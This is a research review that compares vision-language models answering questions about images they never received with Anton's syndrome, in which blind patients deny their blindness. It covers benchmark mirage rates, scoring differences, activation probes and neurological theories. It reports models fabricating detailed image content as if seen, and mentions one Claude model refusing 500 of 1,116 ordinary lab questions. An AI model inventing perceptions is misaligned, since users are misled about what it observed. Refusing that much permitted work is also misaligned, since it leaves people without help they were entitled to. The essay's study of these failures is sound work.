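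The later models fit the idea better. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, the broken-tool rate stayed close to 10% while the missing-image rate rose. Perhaps an explicit error is a more dependable cue than a missing image. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the two tests used different tasks and OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Thinking on both tools that returned errors and missing inputs.

Whisper, the speech recogniser mentioned earlier, can similarly transcribe words from a recording without speech. A silent recording is more like a black image than a missing one, because the system still receives audio. The correct output would be an empty transcript. A system can therefore invent a sentence without a user's question that presupposes there is something to find, although training to transcribe speech may build in a similar presupposition.

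### Why tests of GPT-5 models disagree

GPT-5's rate was above 60% on Phantom-0 but 9% in OpenAI's test. Differences between model versions explain some of the wider disagreement between the two sets of results, given how much OpenAI's own figures changed between August and December 2025, but they cannot explain the gap for GPT-5.

The reasoning setting may explain part of the difference. OpenAI's figures are for the Thinking versions, which produce a long chain of intermediate text before answering, while Asadi and colleagues also ran GPT models with reasoning turned off. Training matters too, because GPT-5 Thinking was trained on requests with missing content, and a chart question without its chart resembles that training more closely than a bare request to name a plant does.

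How often models answer questions about missing images depends heavily on the kind of question. Ahmed and colleagues removed the images from 4,751 questions and gave the questions to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On average, the models answered 86% of the questions about microscope images and practically never declined one. For questions about text in photographs, they answered 33% and declined 49%, and the results for scanned documents were similar. The microscopy questions were multiple choice, while nearly all of those about photographed text and documents were open-ended. A model can pick from a list of options, but it can't work out the total on an unseen invoice from the question alone. Questions about charts are probably more like the invoice question.

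Scoring can shift the result by a similar amount. Ahmed and colleagues sorted replies into answers, explicit declines and empty outputs. Weighted by the number of questions in each subject, their figures are roughly 61% answers, 23% declines and 16% empty outputs. Almost all the empty outputs came from GPT-5.5, which returned nothing for 79% of the questions, perhaps because its reasoning used up the 128-token limit. The Phantom-0 formula counts every reply that doesn't explicitly acknowledge the missing image as a mirage, which would raise the rate from 61% to 77% for the same outputs.

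Studies also use the term "mirage rate" for different measures. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports mirage rates of 57.3% to 75% for 14 models under an ordinary prompt, but every input included an image. The inputs were divided equally among matching images, wrong images from the same field, wrong images from another field and black images. The mirage rate was the number of unsuitable inputs a model answered divided by the number of all inputs, including the suitable ones. A model that answers everything therefore scores 75%, and the lowest reported rate, 57.3%, corresponds to answering 76% of the unsuitable inputs. That rate is close to the 60% from Phantom-0, but this does not show that the two studies agree, because they measured different things on different scales.

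To find out how much of the gap for GPT-5 comes from each difference, someone would have to run both sets of questions on one model, at one reasoning setting, and score them by one rule. The evidence so far shows that wording alone can change a single model's rate by tens of percentage points. A mirage rate therefore depends on the prompt and the scoring rule as well as the model, so quoting it for the model alone is misleading.

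### Models of late 2026

The models in the Phantom-0 study are now several generations old. The broadest results for their successors come from *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,116 laboratory questions in chemistry, biology and materials science. The researchers gave 28 models the questions with the images removed. The models pointed out the missing image and withheld an answer in only 2,888 of 31,248 replies (9.2%).

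The average conceals large differences between companies, as a selection of the models shows.

| Company | Share of replies that cited the missing image and withheld an answer, older models first |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, 13.1%; GPT-5.6 Sol, 15.0%; GPT-6 Astra, 48.0%; GPT-6.1 Sol, 48.5% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.3%; Gemini 4 Argon, 0.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8, 0.4%; Claude Opus 5, 0.0%; Claude Opus 5.5, 3.0% |
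| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6, 14.6%; Kimi K3, 2.4%; Kimi K3.1 Pro, 8.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7, 51.2% |

OpenAI's models changed a lot between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, Google's hardly changed, and Moonshot's moved in both directions. General progress in capability therefore does not seem to remove the behaviour. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest accuracy of all 28 models when the images were present, but was among the least likely to point out when they were missing.

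Subtracting these figures from 100% does not give a mirage rate. The prompt told the models to read the question and images carefully and required an analysis and a final answer in a fixed format, much like the strict prompts that raised GPT-5.2's rate. A reply that noted the missing image but offered a guess counted as an answer. Empty replies and refusals for other reasons did not count as acknowledgements either. The Claude figures are especially hard to interpret because safety filters blocked some of those models' replies. With the images present, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 500 of the 1,116 questions.

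Some answers may also have been legitimate inferences from the text. Han and colleagues had tried to exclude questions that needed no image, but Gemini 4 Argon still answered 31.4% correctly without one. They caution that a model's failure to acknowledge the missing image does not by itself prove that it invented what it wrote. The scoring also favoured guessing, because it counted a withheld answer as wrong and a lucky guess as right.

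The results for GPT-6 Astra are the most informative. It cited the missing image and withheld an answer on 536 questions but not on the other 580, so it can report a missing image but does not do so consistently. In the example given earlier, it described torn-away banks and uprooted trees from a photograph it never received. Since the image was missing in every case, the difference must come from the text of the question, such as how clearly it depends on a picture or how easy it is to produce a plausible answer, apart from random variation between replies.

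## Mental imagery taken for sight, and images inferred from the question

A loss can go unnoticed if something generated internally replaces the missing input. When a blind person mistakes mental images for sight, nothing seems to be missing and no error signal arises. A model might do something similar if it infers from the question what the picture probably showed, then answers as though it had that picture.

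### The patient who saw an exercise book

The neurologists Redlich and Bonvicini proposed the imagery account of Anton's syndrome in the early twentieth century. They thought patients confuse remembered images with perceptions. In their example, which Michel and colleagues quote, a patient hears someone light a match, or feels its warmth, and believes he sees it.

Goldenberg, Müllbacher and Nowak (1995), in *Imagery without perception*, developed the idea from a single case, the patient mentioned earlier who mistook a comb for a small exercise book. The patient was a woman, though Michel and colleagues refer to her as a man. Strokes on both sides of the back of her brain had left her completely blind. When her doctor asked whether the exercise book might come from her memory and not really be there, she answered, "I do see that there is an exercise book."

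Goldenberg and colleagues could often trace what their patient claimed to see to something she had heard or touched. They suggest that her brain turned sounds and touch into visual images, which she mistook for things she was seeing. On this account, a patient who hears jingling keys pictures them and reports seeing them. Context could also shape the images. The 61-year-old man who reported a white coat when staff showed him scissors may have heard a voice at his bedside and pictured the person who was probably speaking.

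The woman who called a pen a fish fits this account less well, unless a sound or memory that nobody noticed made her think of one. But almost any answer could be explained by a cue that nobody noticed. Doctors could test the account by jingling keys out of the patient's reach while holding up a cup. If the patient reported keys, the sound would be the likely source.

### Imagery after the visual cortex is destroyed

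The account requires that patients can still form visual images after the damage that blinded them. Researchers have disagreed about whether imagery needs the primary visual cortex, and they can test this by studying people with cortical blindness.

Goldenberg and colleagues' patient correctly answered questions about the shapes of letters and the shapes and colours of objects. An MRI scan showed that the strokes had destroyed all of her primary visual cortex except small remnants on the left. *Imagery without perception* leaves open the possibility that such remnants are necessary for imagery, because no earlier case of denied blindness had unequivocally shown that the area was completely destroyed.

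Other cases suggest that visual imagery may not depend on the remnants. In *Cortical blindness and visual imagery* (1995), Chatterjee and Southwood studied three cortically blind patients and concluded that people can recall visual images from memory without the primary visual cortex. *A cortically blind patient with preserved visual imagery* (Zago, Corti and colleagues, 2010) describes a patient with Anton's syndrome who could still visualise objects, colours and spatial arrangements. Three kinds of scan indicated that the damage to the primary visual cortex was probably complete on both sides, though a scan could miss a small area of working tissue.

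Imagery can therefore survive the loss of sight, so patients could be mistaking it for sight, but this doesn't show that they are. Barojas-Alvarez and colleagues point out that most people with cortical blindness neither deny it nor confabulate. If many of them can also still picture things, as these cases suggest, then they can tell that they are picturing those things rather than seeing them.

### When an image passes for a perception

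A patient can mistake imagery for sight only if reality monitoring also fails. This ability is not trivial even in healthy people. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) argue in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* that imagination helps people plan, remember and decide, but also puts them at risk of mistaking a simulation for reality.

Experiments can produce small errors of this kind in people with normal sight. Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues (2021), in *Mistaking imagination for reality*, asked participants to imagine a striped pattern while trying to detect faint real ones. Participants were more likely to report that a pattern was there when they were imagining the same one, and expectation did not explain the effect. People with more vivid imagery were generally more likely to report a pattern, whatever they were imagining.

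People can also mistake sight for mental imagery. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* recounts a classic experiment in which Perky showed people dimly lit pictures of objects while they were describing those objects. The participants took the pictures for their own imagery, an error now known as the Perky effect.

The brain could tell imagery from sight by tracking its intention to imagine and discounting the resulting images. Or it could rely on signal strength, because imagined signals are generally weaker than perceived ones. In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) tested both possibilities with one trial per participant, since people quickly learn that real patterns sometimes appear. They found that imagined and perceived signals mix, and that people judge whether something is real by the strength of the mixture.

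If the same rule applies after cortical blindness, imagery no longer competes with strong signals from the eyes. The brain might then lower its standard for what counts as real until ordinary imagery meets it. This is speculation, since the experiments tested sighted people with faint striped patterns, which are much simpler than an exercise book.

Strength cannot be the only criterion, because the hallucinations of Charles Bonnet syndrome can be vivid and patients still know that they are unreal. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, separate a perceptual level of reality monitoring from a cognitive one. In a lucid dream, the experience feels real but the dreamer knows that it isn't, and patients with Charles Bonnet syndrome are in a similar position. The imagery account of Anton's syndrome requires monitoring to fail at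 both levels. The patient with the exercise book rejected her doctor's correct suggestion that it came from memory.

Brain scans provide some indirect support. Michel and colleagues cite two studies in which the damage that causes Anton's syndrome was connected to areas involved in reality monitoring and metacognition. One of the studies also implicated the hippocampus, which is important for memory and might supply the images. Michel and colleagues call the idea that patients mistake memories for perceptions speculative.

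### Patients whom imagery doesn't explain

The most serious difficulty is that many patients describe nothing. Levine's patient, for example, would not guess how many fingers the doctor was holding up. Another difficulty is that the brain would have to fill in an entire visual field. It routinely fills in the blind spot of each eye, and some people who have lost half of their visual field fill in material across its midline, but Michel and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone fills in the whole field.

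Recovery is hard to explain too. If imagery had been hiding the blindness, either the images would have to stop as patients recovered, or patients would have to realise they had been imagining things. Michel and colleagues note that patients don't specifically report either. This objection is weaker than the others, because most reports are short and doctors may not have asked. Returning sight could also supply stronger signals, so that patients would no longer mistake imagery for sight. Awareness does often return together with some vision.

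Mental imagery could still explain the cases in which patients describe detailed scenes. Michel and colleagues treat it as one of several ways patients come to deny their blindness.

### Asking a model to guess

A model that describes a missing image might likewise have formed an internal representation of one, or it might have picked a likely answer from the text alone. Ahmed and colleagues give a formula for the first possibility, in which the model averages its answers over the images that the question makes likely. They assume this process and did not observe it.

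Asadi and colleagues looked for a difference by asking GPT-5.1 the same questions in two ways, both without the image. In what they call mirage mode, they told the model to answer from the image without mentioning that it was missing. In guess mode, they added that the image had been removed and told the model to take its best guess and explain its choice. If GPT-5.1 were guessing in both cases, the added sentences should make little difference.

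Accuracy was lower in guess mode than in mirage mode on all three benchmarks that Asadi and colleagues used: MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MMMU-Pro (30 academic subjects). On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 did better in mirage mode in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. If the two prompts worked equally well, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about once in a thousand times.

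Asadi and colleagues infer that the model operates in two ways. When told to guess, it relies cautiously on what it can deduce from the question. When it answers as though it had an image, it also uses patterns in the questions that people would not notice. They acknowledge that they did not observe the mechanism.

The added sentences may simply have made the model more cautious, so that it declined more often or avoided answers it could not justify. Ahmed and colleagues instructed Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, to abstain where appropriate. This cut its mirage rate from 45% to 7%, but the model also declined 38% of the questions that came with the correct image, up from 2%. The comparison with GPT-5.1 is loose, because GPT-5.1 had to guess, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B was invited to abstain.

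The guess prompt was also contradictory, because it kept the original instruction to answer from the provided image. It also included an instruction to guess from knowledge and give a reason, which could steer the model away from a statistical association that happened to be correct. Small cues in a prompt can affect scores considerably when there is no image. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on questions without images when the prompt included the name of the benchmark they came from. Both GPT-5.1 prompts included the benchmark's name, so that cue does not explain the gap, but other differences in wording might.

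Asadi and colleagues' own work also shows that a model can succeed without anything like an image. They trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On a held-out test, it outperformed the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than ten per cent on average. Its explanations could be hard to distinguish from those of models that accept images. Patterns in the text were evidently enough for it to answer the questions, though special training on one benchmark may have taught it methods that GPT-5.1 doesn't use.

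Two more prompts would help to distinguish between the explanations. One would tell the model that the image is missing but ask it to imagine a likely image before answering. The other would tell the model that the image is missing without asking for a guess or a reason. If the first prompt restored the lost accuracy and the second did not, that would support the idea of a stand-in picture.

### Looking for mirages inside the model

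In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a much larger Qwen3 model. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect one fact from those activations. They mainly wanted to know whether a model that has the image sometimes answers as though it didn't, so they ran the probes with images present. The results therefore apply only indirectly to missing images.

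Ben-Levi and colleagues could not tell from a reply alone whether the model had used the image. As a substitute label for image use, they asked the model each question with and without its image and compared the replies.

- They labelled the reply with the image "mirage-like" if both replies gave the same answer in similar words. Similarity meant a score above 0.7 on a scale where 1 indicates the same words in the same proportions, regardless of order.
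- They labelled it "non-mirage-like" if, without the image, the model expressed uncertainty because of the missing picture or declared the question unanswerable.
- They set aside cases in which the model answered without the image but gave a different answer, or a differently worded one, with it.

These labels are only a proxy for whether a model used the image. Suppose a model uses an X-ray to correctly report no fracture, but would have guessed "no fracture" without it. Its reply counts as mirage-like even though it used the image. Conversely, a model may report that an image is missing in one run and ignore an image it was given in the next.

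A probe might also learn irrelevant differences, such as the topic of the question. To limit this, Ben-Levi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini reword each question four times without changing its meaning. If the five versions produced both a mirage-like and a non-mirage-like reply, the researchers kept one of each as a matched pair, with the same image and nearly the same question. This left 164 samples for Ovis and 738 for Qwen, from the benchmarks MMMU-Pro, MedXpertQA and VQA-RAD (a set of questions about radiology images). They dropped a third model and a fourth benchmark, MicroVQA, because these yielded too few non-mirage replies.

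They then trained four kinds of probe. The first was a linear probe that used one layer of the model at a time. The second was a small neural network that did the same but could detect more complicated patterns. The third was a linear probe that used all the layers together. The fourth used the difference between the activations with the image and those without it. For comparison, they trained a classifier that used only the words of the reply. The test sets were balanced, so guessing would be right half the time.

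| Accuracy after training on matched pairs | Ovis, VQA-RAD | Ovis, MMMU-Pro | Ovis, MedXpertQA | Qwen, VQA-RAD | Qwen, MMMU-Pro | Qwen, MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one layer | 75.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% | 57.8% | 57.2% |
| Neural network, one layer | 72.2% | 62.6% | 64.0% | 72.4% | 59.6% | 57.4% |
| Linear, all layers | 67.0% | 58.2% | 52.0% | 67.4% | 53.4% | 50.6% |
| Linear, difference with and without image | 97.4% | 90.8% | 71.0% | 96.0% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
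| Words of the reply only | 61.9% | 57.7% | 66.7% | 59.1% | 54.8% | 45.5% |

The probe figures in the table are for the residual stream, the main set of activations that each layer updates and passes on. The ordinary linear probe beat the word classifier by 13 percentage points on VQA-RAD for both models, which suggests that the activations hold some information about the label beyond the wording of the reply. Elsewhere the advantage was often small. It was about one point for Ovis on MedXpertQA, which had 18 matched samples. When Ben-Levi and colleagues used all their labelled examples instead of matched pairs, the word classifier beat the linear probe on every benchmark for both models.

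The labelling rule probably accounts for part of the difference probe's high accuracy. Under this rule, a reply is mirage-like when the replies with and without the image closely resemble each other. The probe compares the activations from those same two conversations, including the replies, so it could succeed simply by detecting that the replies are alike.

Ahmed and colleagues' experiments suggest that the method can still detect something useful. They reran the released code on Qwen2.5-VL-7B but trained the probe to recognise whether the image suited the question. Their variant used the same reply in both passes, so the probe could not rely on differences between replies. It scored a random unsuitable input higher than a random suitable one about 93% of the time. However, this result shows how well the probe detects unsuitable inputs, not whether it can tell that a particular reply was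 a mirage. The comparison also needs a second run without the image, which a model does not perform when it answers a question normally.

### Invented images and text shortcuts

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages have two sources. One is a "spurious image", false visual content that the model builds internally and answers from. The other is a textual bias, where the model bypasses visual content and answers from the language prior, meaning what the wording of the question makes likely.

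*NoLan* (2026) describes a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs. LLaVA-1.5-13b, an older model, produced the word "seven" whether or not it received the picture. This is a text shortcut: the phrase "seven dwarfs" is so common that the model could produce the word without picturing them.

The evidence for spurious images is less direct. Probes worked best on VQA-RAD, and Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest this is because mirages on that benchmark come mostly from spurious images, while those on the other benchmarks are a mix of the two kinds. GPT-5 mini classified 98% of the VQA-RAD questions that drew mirage-like replies as needing an image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA.

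But when Ben-Levi and colleagues trained probes separately on the questions that needed an image and those that didn't, accuracy stayed at around 60%. If the mixture had been the problem, separating the questions should have helped. They respond that what a person needs an image for may differ from what a model needs one for, and introduce a measure based on the model itself, the Prior Harnessing Index:

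PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

A positive index means that the question's text makes the correct answer more probable. For Ovis, the index averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. Text therefore helped Ovis least on VQA-RAD, as it should if the proposal is correct. On that benchmark, mirage-like replies were also more common where the index was low (correlation −0.36). The correlation on MMMU-Pro was also negative (−0.23), although text shortcuts should be more common there.

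These results do not show that the models form a false image. A probe can do better on one benchmark than another for other reasons, such as question format, and VQA-RAD includes yes/no and free-form questions while the other two are multiple choice. No probe tested whether the activations represented particular invented content, such as a shadow on a lung, before the model mentioned it. Ben-Levi and colleagues also did not alter the activations to see whether the reply changed, so their findings are correlational. They present the two sources as a hypothesis, although the subtitle of the conference version of *Mirage Probes* refers to the "construction of false images".

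They also found no mirage signal in the visual encoder or the projector. This was inevitable for matched pairs, because both replies concern the same image and these components process it without the question. The result therefore isn't evidence against spurious images, but any evidence for them has to come from the language model's activations.

When a model is given a real picture, some false answers that look invented may be misreadings of the image rather than products of text. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) examined models that wrongly reported attributes of objects, such as their material. Signals from the image predicted these errors better than the answers the model leaned toward without an image did.

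### How the two divisions compare

It is reasonable to compare the patient who saw an exercise book to a model that invents an image. Levine's patient, who only denied being blind, does not match a model that takes a text shortcut, because the model gives an answer and the patient gave none.

Someone who answers from general knowledge is a better human counterpart to the text shortcut. Michel and colleagues quote a man who had lost his colour vision without noticing. Asked whether colourless food had bothered him, he replied, "You just know what color your food is." A patient with Anton's syndrome could also report that a doctor is wearing a white coat because doctors often do, without picturing one. Confabulation in patients may therefore have both sources that Ben-Levi and colleagues propose for models, and bare denial needs a separate explanation.

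Imagery and perception activate similar codes in the brain's sensory areas, so a patient's imagery could plausibly replace the lost visual input. But a model that receives no image has no image tokens to replace, so if it forms anything like an image, it must do so in the activations computed from the text.

### What the words can show about experience

The woman who insisted that she saw an exercise book may have had a vivid visual experience, or she may have experienced nothing visual and still been convinced that she was seeing. Her words and her correct answers about letters and colours fit both possibilities. *Loss of imagery phenomenology with intact visuo-spatial task performance* (2010) describes a patient, MX, who abruptly lost the ability to picture things and reported almost no imagery, yet performed normally on standard imagery tests. People can apparently pass such tests without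 the experience the tests are supposed to measure, unless MX was wrong about his own experience.

A model's words are even weaker evidence of what produced them. Asadi and colleagues' text-only model could not receive images, but it learned from examples to write as though it had one. A sentence such as "the image shows a shadow on the left lung" therefore doesn't reveal whether the model received an image, formed an internal substitute for one, or experienced anything.

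## How people notice that they have gone blind, and how noticing fails

Mental imagery doesn't explain Levine's patient, who described nothing but still insisted that he could see well. Levine argued in 1990 that people have to infer a loss of sight because they don't feel it directly, and that they sometimes fail to make the inference.

### Blindness as a discovery

In cortical blindness, the visual cortex doesn't work, and a person may have no visual experience at all, rather than seeing black. That lack need not feel like anything, just as people don't see a black region behind their own heads. The person may therefore not notice the blindness at once, although most people would expect to, because they imagine going blind as the lights going out.

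If Levine was right, people who go blind through brain damage learn about it much as a bystander would, from collisions, missed objects and failed tests. The best support comes from people who lose only part of their vision. *Protocol for measuring the effects of cortical scotoma on visual space perception*, a study plan, notes that people are generally unaware of a new blind area in the first hours and days, even when it covers half of the visual field, and that they come to understand it through difficulties in daily life. According to the review *Adaptation to poststroke visual field loss*, Celesia, Brigell and Vaphiades studied patients with this kind of loss and concluded that those who were unaware of it mostly hadn't discovered it. They attributed the unawareness only occasionally to inattention to one side or general cognitive impairment. The man who had lost his colour vision without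 noticing was astonished when doctors confronted him with the loss, and he blamed poor lighting, much as Harpaste did.

Unawareness of total blindness is harder to explain on Levine's account. Someone who has lost half of the visual field can turn their head and miss little, but a totally blind person constantly encounters evidence of blindness. Confusion or poor memory could explain why that evidence doesn't persuade them, and many of the patients described earlier had one or the other. But Michel and colleagues cite a 2009 report of a patient with Anton's syndrome and preserved cognition, so general impairment can't be the whole explanation.

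### How a mismatch becomes a belief

Michel and colleagues build Levine's idea into the steps listed earlier. Suppose a patient who has just gone blind turns towards a nurse's voice. The patient's brain uses memory and context to predict what they should see, such as a face. It compares this prediction with what the visual system delivers, which is nothing, and the difference produces an error signal. The metacognitive system then combines that signal with the patient's existing beliefs about their eyesight. If all goes well, the patient concludes that something is wrong with their vision.

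In the last step, the patient has to generalise from an error signal about one missing face to a belief about their eyesight as a whole. A lifetime of normal sight is evidence against blindness, and a dark room would explain the missing face just as well. Patients who blame the lighting may therefore have registered the mismatch but concluded that the room is dark. Michel and colleagues don't offer this explanation.

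The slogan for this account of visual metacognition is "no news is good news". People assume that their sight works until they get an error signal. This is sensible for almost everyone, since sight rarely fails without producing some mismatch. The assumption is wrong when the damage that causes blindness also prevents the signal.

### A worked example

The following illustration uses invented numbers to show when silence is good evidence. Suppose that 1% of a group of people are blind, and that everyone has an internal alarm for blindness. It sounds in 95% of blind people and, by mistake, in 2% of sighted people. For someone whose alarm is silent, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives:

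P(blind | silence) = (0.05 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0005

The chance of blindness has fallen from 1% to about 0.05%, so the person is right to find the silence reassuring. But if they know that the alarm no longer exists, the chance should stay at 1%, because there would be silence whether they were blind or not.

The table gives the same calculation for 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are blind. It also includes a case more like a stroke, in which going blind destroys the alarm nine times out of ten.

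| State of the alarm | Blind, alarm silent | Sighted, alarm silent | Chance that a person with a silent alarm is blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works in everyone | 50 | 97,020 | 0.05% |
| Destroyed in everyone | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| Destroyed in 90% of blind people | 905 | 97,020 | 0.9% |

In the last case, the alarm's silence is almost no evidence that a person can see. A person who doesn't know this will reason as though the alarm worked, and will put the chance of blindness at about one-eighteenth of its true value.

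Trusting an alarm that no longer works also makes later evidence of blindness less convincing. Suppose a blind person always fails to count a doctor's fingers, and a sighted person fails once in a hundred tries. One failure should raise the chance of blindness from 1% to about 50%. For someone who has taken the alarm's silence as evidence of sight, it raises the chance from 0.05% to only about 5%. A second failure would raise it to 84%, if the two failures were independent. Trusting a broken alarm therefore explains why a patient might dismiss one failed test, but not many.

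Failures in the same room may not be independent, though. If darkness explains the first, it also explains the second, so a patient who blames the lighting can keep that explanation through repeated tests. The arithmetic shows what a careful reasoner should conclude, but it isn't evidence that the brain calculates this way.

### Where noticing can fail

Michel and colleagues locate the failure in one of three places: filled-in input, missing expectations or faulty metacognition.

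The filled-in input explanation is a version of the imagery account. Mental images take the place of the missing input, so the comparison shows nothing missing. This explanation could apply only to patients who describe objects.

Michel and colleagues suggest that patients who deny their blindness but describe nothing lack expectations of what they should see. Someone who is asked whether their sight has changed may try to picture how things used to look. If the damaged areas are the ones that would produce the picture, they can picture no more than they can see, so they notice no difference. This could be tested, because if it is right, these patients should be poor at visualising, whereas patients who can still visualise should either know they are blind or mistake their imagery for sight.

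People with glaucoma, an eye disease that may take 10 to 15 years to run its course, may also come to expect the vision they have. Some even claim that their sight has improved. Such slow adjustment cannot explain denial that begins within hours of a stroke.

Faulty metacognition is different because an error signal may arise without changing what the person believes. *Unawareness of deficits in neuropsychological syndromes* (McGlynn and Schacter, 1989) retells a case from 1924 that looks like an example. A woman whose left side was paralysed after a stroke remembered falling and being unable to get up. "It is curious, it is as if I had been paralysed," she said. Her doctor, Joltrain, noticed no other mental change. Although she had named the right conclusion herself, she remained unaware of the paralysis until she died 20 days later.

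The evidence for faulty metacognition in blindness is mostly indirect. Metacognition depends on the prefrontal and cingulate cortex, and the rare patients with Anton's syndrome whose blindness comes from damage before the visual cortex tend to have prefrontal damage too. About 75% of people with frontotemporal dementia, which wastes the frontal and temporal lobes, are unaware that they are ill. Michel and colleagues also cite a study of people who had lost half of their visual field, in which those unaware of the loss were overconfident when solving riddles. This overconfidence can't come from the visual loss itself, but it could predate their strokes or be another result of the damage. Barojas-Alvarez and colleagues link poor metacognition to damage in the right frontal and parietal lobes, and note that damage to the right hemisphere can also lead to Cotard syndrome, a delusion of being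 dead.

A patient may also adjust to a loss without acknowledging it. Some people who have lost half their visual field turn their head or eyes more often to compensate, which Michel and colleagues take as a possible sign of implicit insight. The habit could delay explicit insight by leaving fewer mismatches to notice, or it could prompt explicit insight if the person wonders why they keep turning their head.

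The slogan fits two of the three failures better than the third. Filled-in input and missing expectations both prevent an error signal. With faulty metacognition, there may be an error signal, but it changes nothing. Even if Michel and colleagues are right about Anton's syndrome in general, a missing error signal would explain only some of the patients.

### The cognitive awareness model

Part of this framework comes from the cognitive awareness model, which Agnew and Morris proposed in 1998 to explain why many people with Alzheimer's disease don't realise that their memory is failing. Morris later developed it with Mograbi. In the model, a comparator checks how well someone has just done at a task against a stored record of their abilities, the "personal database". If they have done worse than the record implies, the comparator updates the record and alerts a metacognitive awareness system.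 The person becomes aware of the problem only after this alert.

In the model, unawareness can arise at several points. In primary anosognosia the awareness system fails, in executive anosognosia the comparator fails, and in mnemonic anosognosia the database does not take in new information. Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi (2020), in *The Petrified Self 10 Years After*, consider the mnemonic form the main one in Alzheimer's disease. In one study they review, patients judged their own performance more accurately just after a test than before it, but an hour later their estimates were as poor as at the start. They had apparently noticed their mistakes but did not retain what they had learned about themselves.

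In *Anosognosia, autobiographical memory and self knowledge in Alzheimer's disease* (2013), Morris and Mograbi added local comparators for perception and movement to cover blindness and paralysis. A person whose local visual comparator failed would be unaware only of visual problems. Failure of the general comparator would leave a person unaware of problems of every kind, like the patient described earlier who had lost both eyes and injured both frontal lobes.

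The older comparator model and the framework of Michel and colleagues differ mainly in what they compare. The older model needs a task the person can fail, such as counting fingers. The framework compares visual signals with visual expectations, so a mismatch could arise while the patient lies in bed doing nothing. Michel and colleagues also object that the older model has no place for hallucinations, and that a failed local comparator could mean several things, including a lack of expectations and an inability to register that a signal is absent. Their account is more specific about blindness, but the older model has more experimental support, nearly all of it from people with dementia.

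### Rival explanations

The oldest rival explanation is Anton's own idea that damage cuts the visual areas off from speech, which the neurologist Norman Geschwind revived in 1965. A patient whose speech areas receive no input from the visual areas could not report the loss and might give a plausible answer instead. Michel and colleagues object that such patients should still be able to show their blindness without words, and they don't. The woman who denied any visual loss but felt for her utensils may be a partial exception, though people can search by touch for other reasons. Disconnection is also compatible with a missing error signal, since it may be one way the signal fails to reach the systems that need it.

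Another rival explanation is that the denial is a way of coping. McGlynn and Schacter call this "motivated denial", meaning that the patient is in some sense aware of the loss but unwilling to face it. Gainotti (2026) points out in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial* that Babinski already allowed for both this possibility and a true lack of knowledge. The main evidence comes from paralysis. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* summarises work in which Weinstein and Kahn asked patients' relatives and close associates what the patients had been like before they fell ill. According to these accounts, patients who were unaware of their deficits had relied more on denial in the past. However, relatives who have just watched someone deny being paralysed may remember earlier denials more readily.

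Several observations count against coping as a general explanation. McGlynn and Schacter describe a 76-year-old woman who knew that her memory was poor and her left arm was paralysed but denied that her left leg was. A wish to avoid distress doesn't obviously explain why she would admit the first two and deny the third. Unawareness of paralysis also usually follows damage to the right side of the brain, although paralysis on either side of the body is distressing. Michel and colleagues add that people with partial visual loss usually accept it once they see objective proof. This argument is weaker for Anton's syndrome, where some patients reject the proof. The fact that awareness often returns along with some sight doesn't count against coping, because blindness may be easier to admit once it has begun to improve.

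Neglect, a failure to attend to one side of space, often occurs together with unawareness of a loss. In *Unawareness of disease following lesions of the right hemisphere* (1986), Bisiach and colleagues studied 97 people with right-sided brain damage. Some were unaware of a visual or motor loss but had no neglect, and others had neglect but knew about their loss. Neglect also can't explain why someone would overlook a loss of colour vision or a blind spot in the centre of the visual field. Unawareness therefore doesn't require neglect, though a more general problem of attention might still contribute to Anton's syndrome.

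Patients might also forget what normal sight was like or how badly they did on the last test. Forgetting the tests would explain why some patients still deny their blindness after repeated testing, which mistakenly trusting the absence of a warning signal does not. It could apply to the man with severe memory problems who never accepted that he had been blind. But patients with Anton's syndrome usually learn over time that they are blind and remember it, whereas unawareness in Alzheimer's disease often persists and gets worse. Many people who fail to notice a partial loss of vision also have no memory problem.

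### What the damaged areas connect to

Two research groups have looked for brain networks common to the damage in different patients. Kletenik, Gaudet and colleagues (2023), in *Network Localization of Awareness in Visual and Motor Anosognosia*, used lesion network mapping. In this method, researchers take the location of each patient's damage and look up which other regions are normally active in step with it, using data on connections from healthy people rather than the patients.

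Kletenik and colleagues analysed 267 lesions from people with visual loss or weakness, some aware of their deficit and some not, using brain scans of 1,000 healthy people as the reference. Lesions that caused unawareness of visual loss were connected to the visual association cortex, which processes signals from the primary visual cortex, and to the posterior cingulate. Lesions that caused unawareness of weakness were connected to the insula, the supplementary motor area and the anterior cingulate. Both kinds were connected to the hippocampus and precuneus, which are associated with memory.

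In Medical Xpress' *Study identifies brain network connections associated with anosognosia* (2023), Kletenik interprets the finding to mean that people need these memory structures to compare what they see with stored information and to update their view of their own abilities. His interpretation matches the expectation and comparison steps well. But a connection to the hippocampus does not show what the hippocampus was doing, and it is also consistent with simple forgetting. Kletenik also co-authored the framework that Michel and colleagues propose, so the two publications are not independent.

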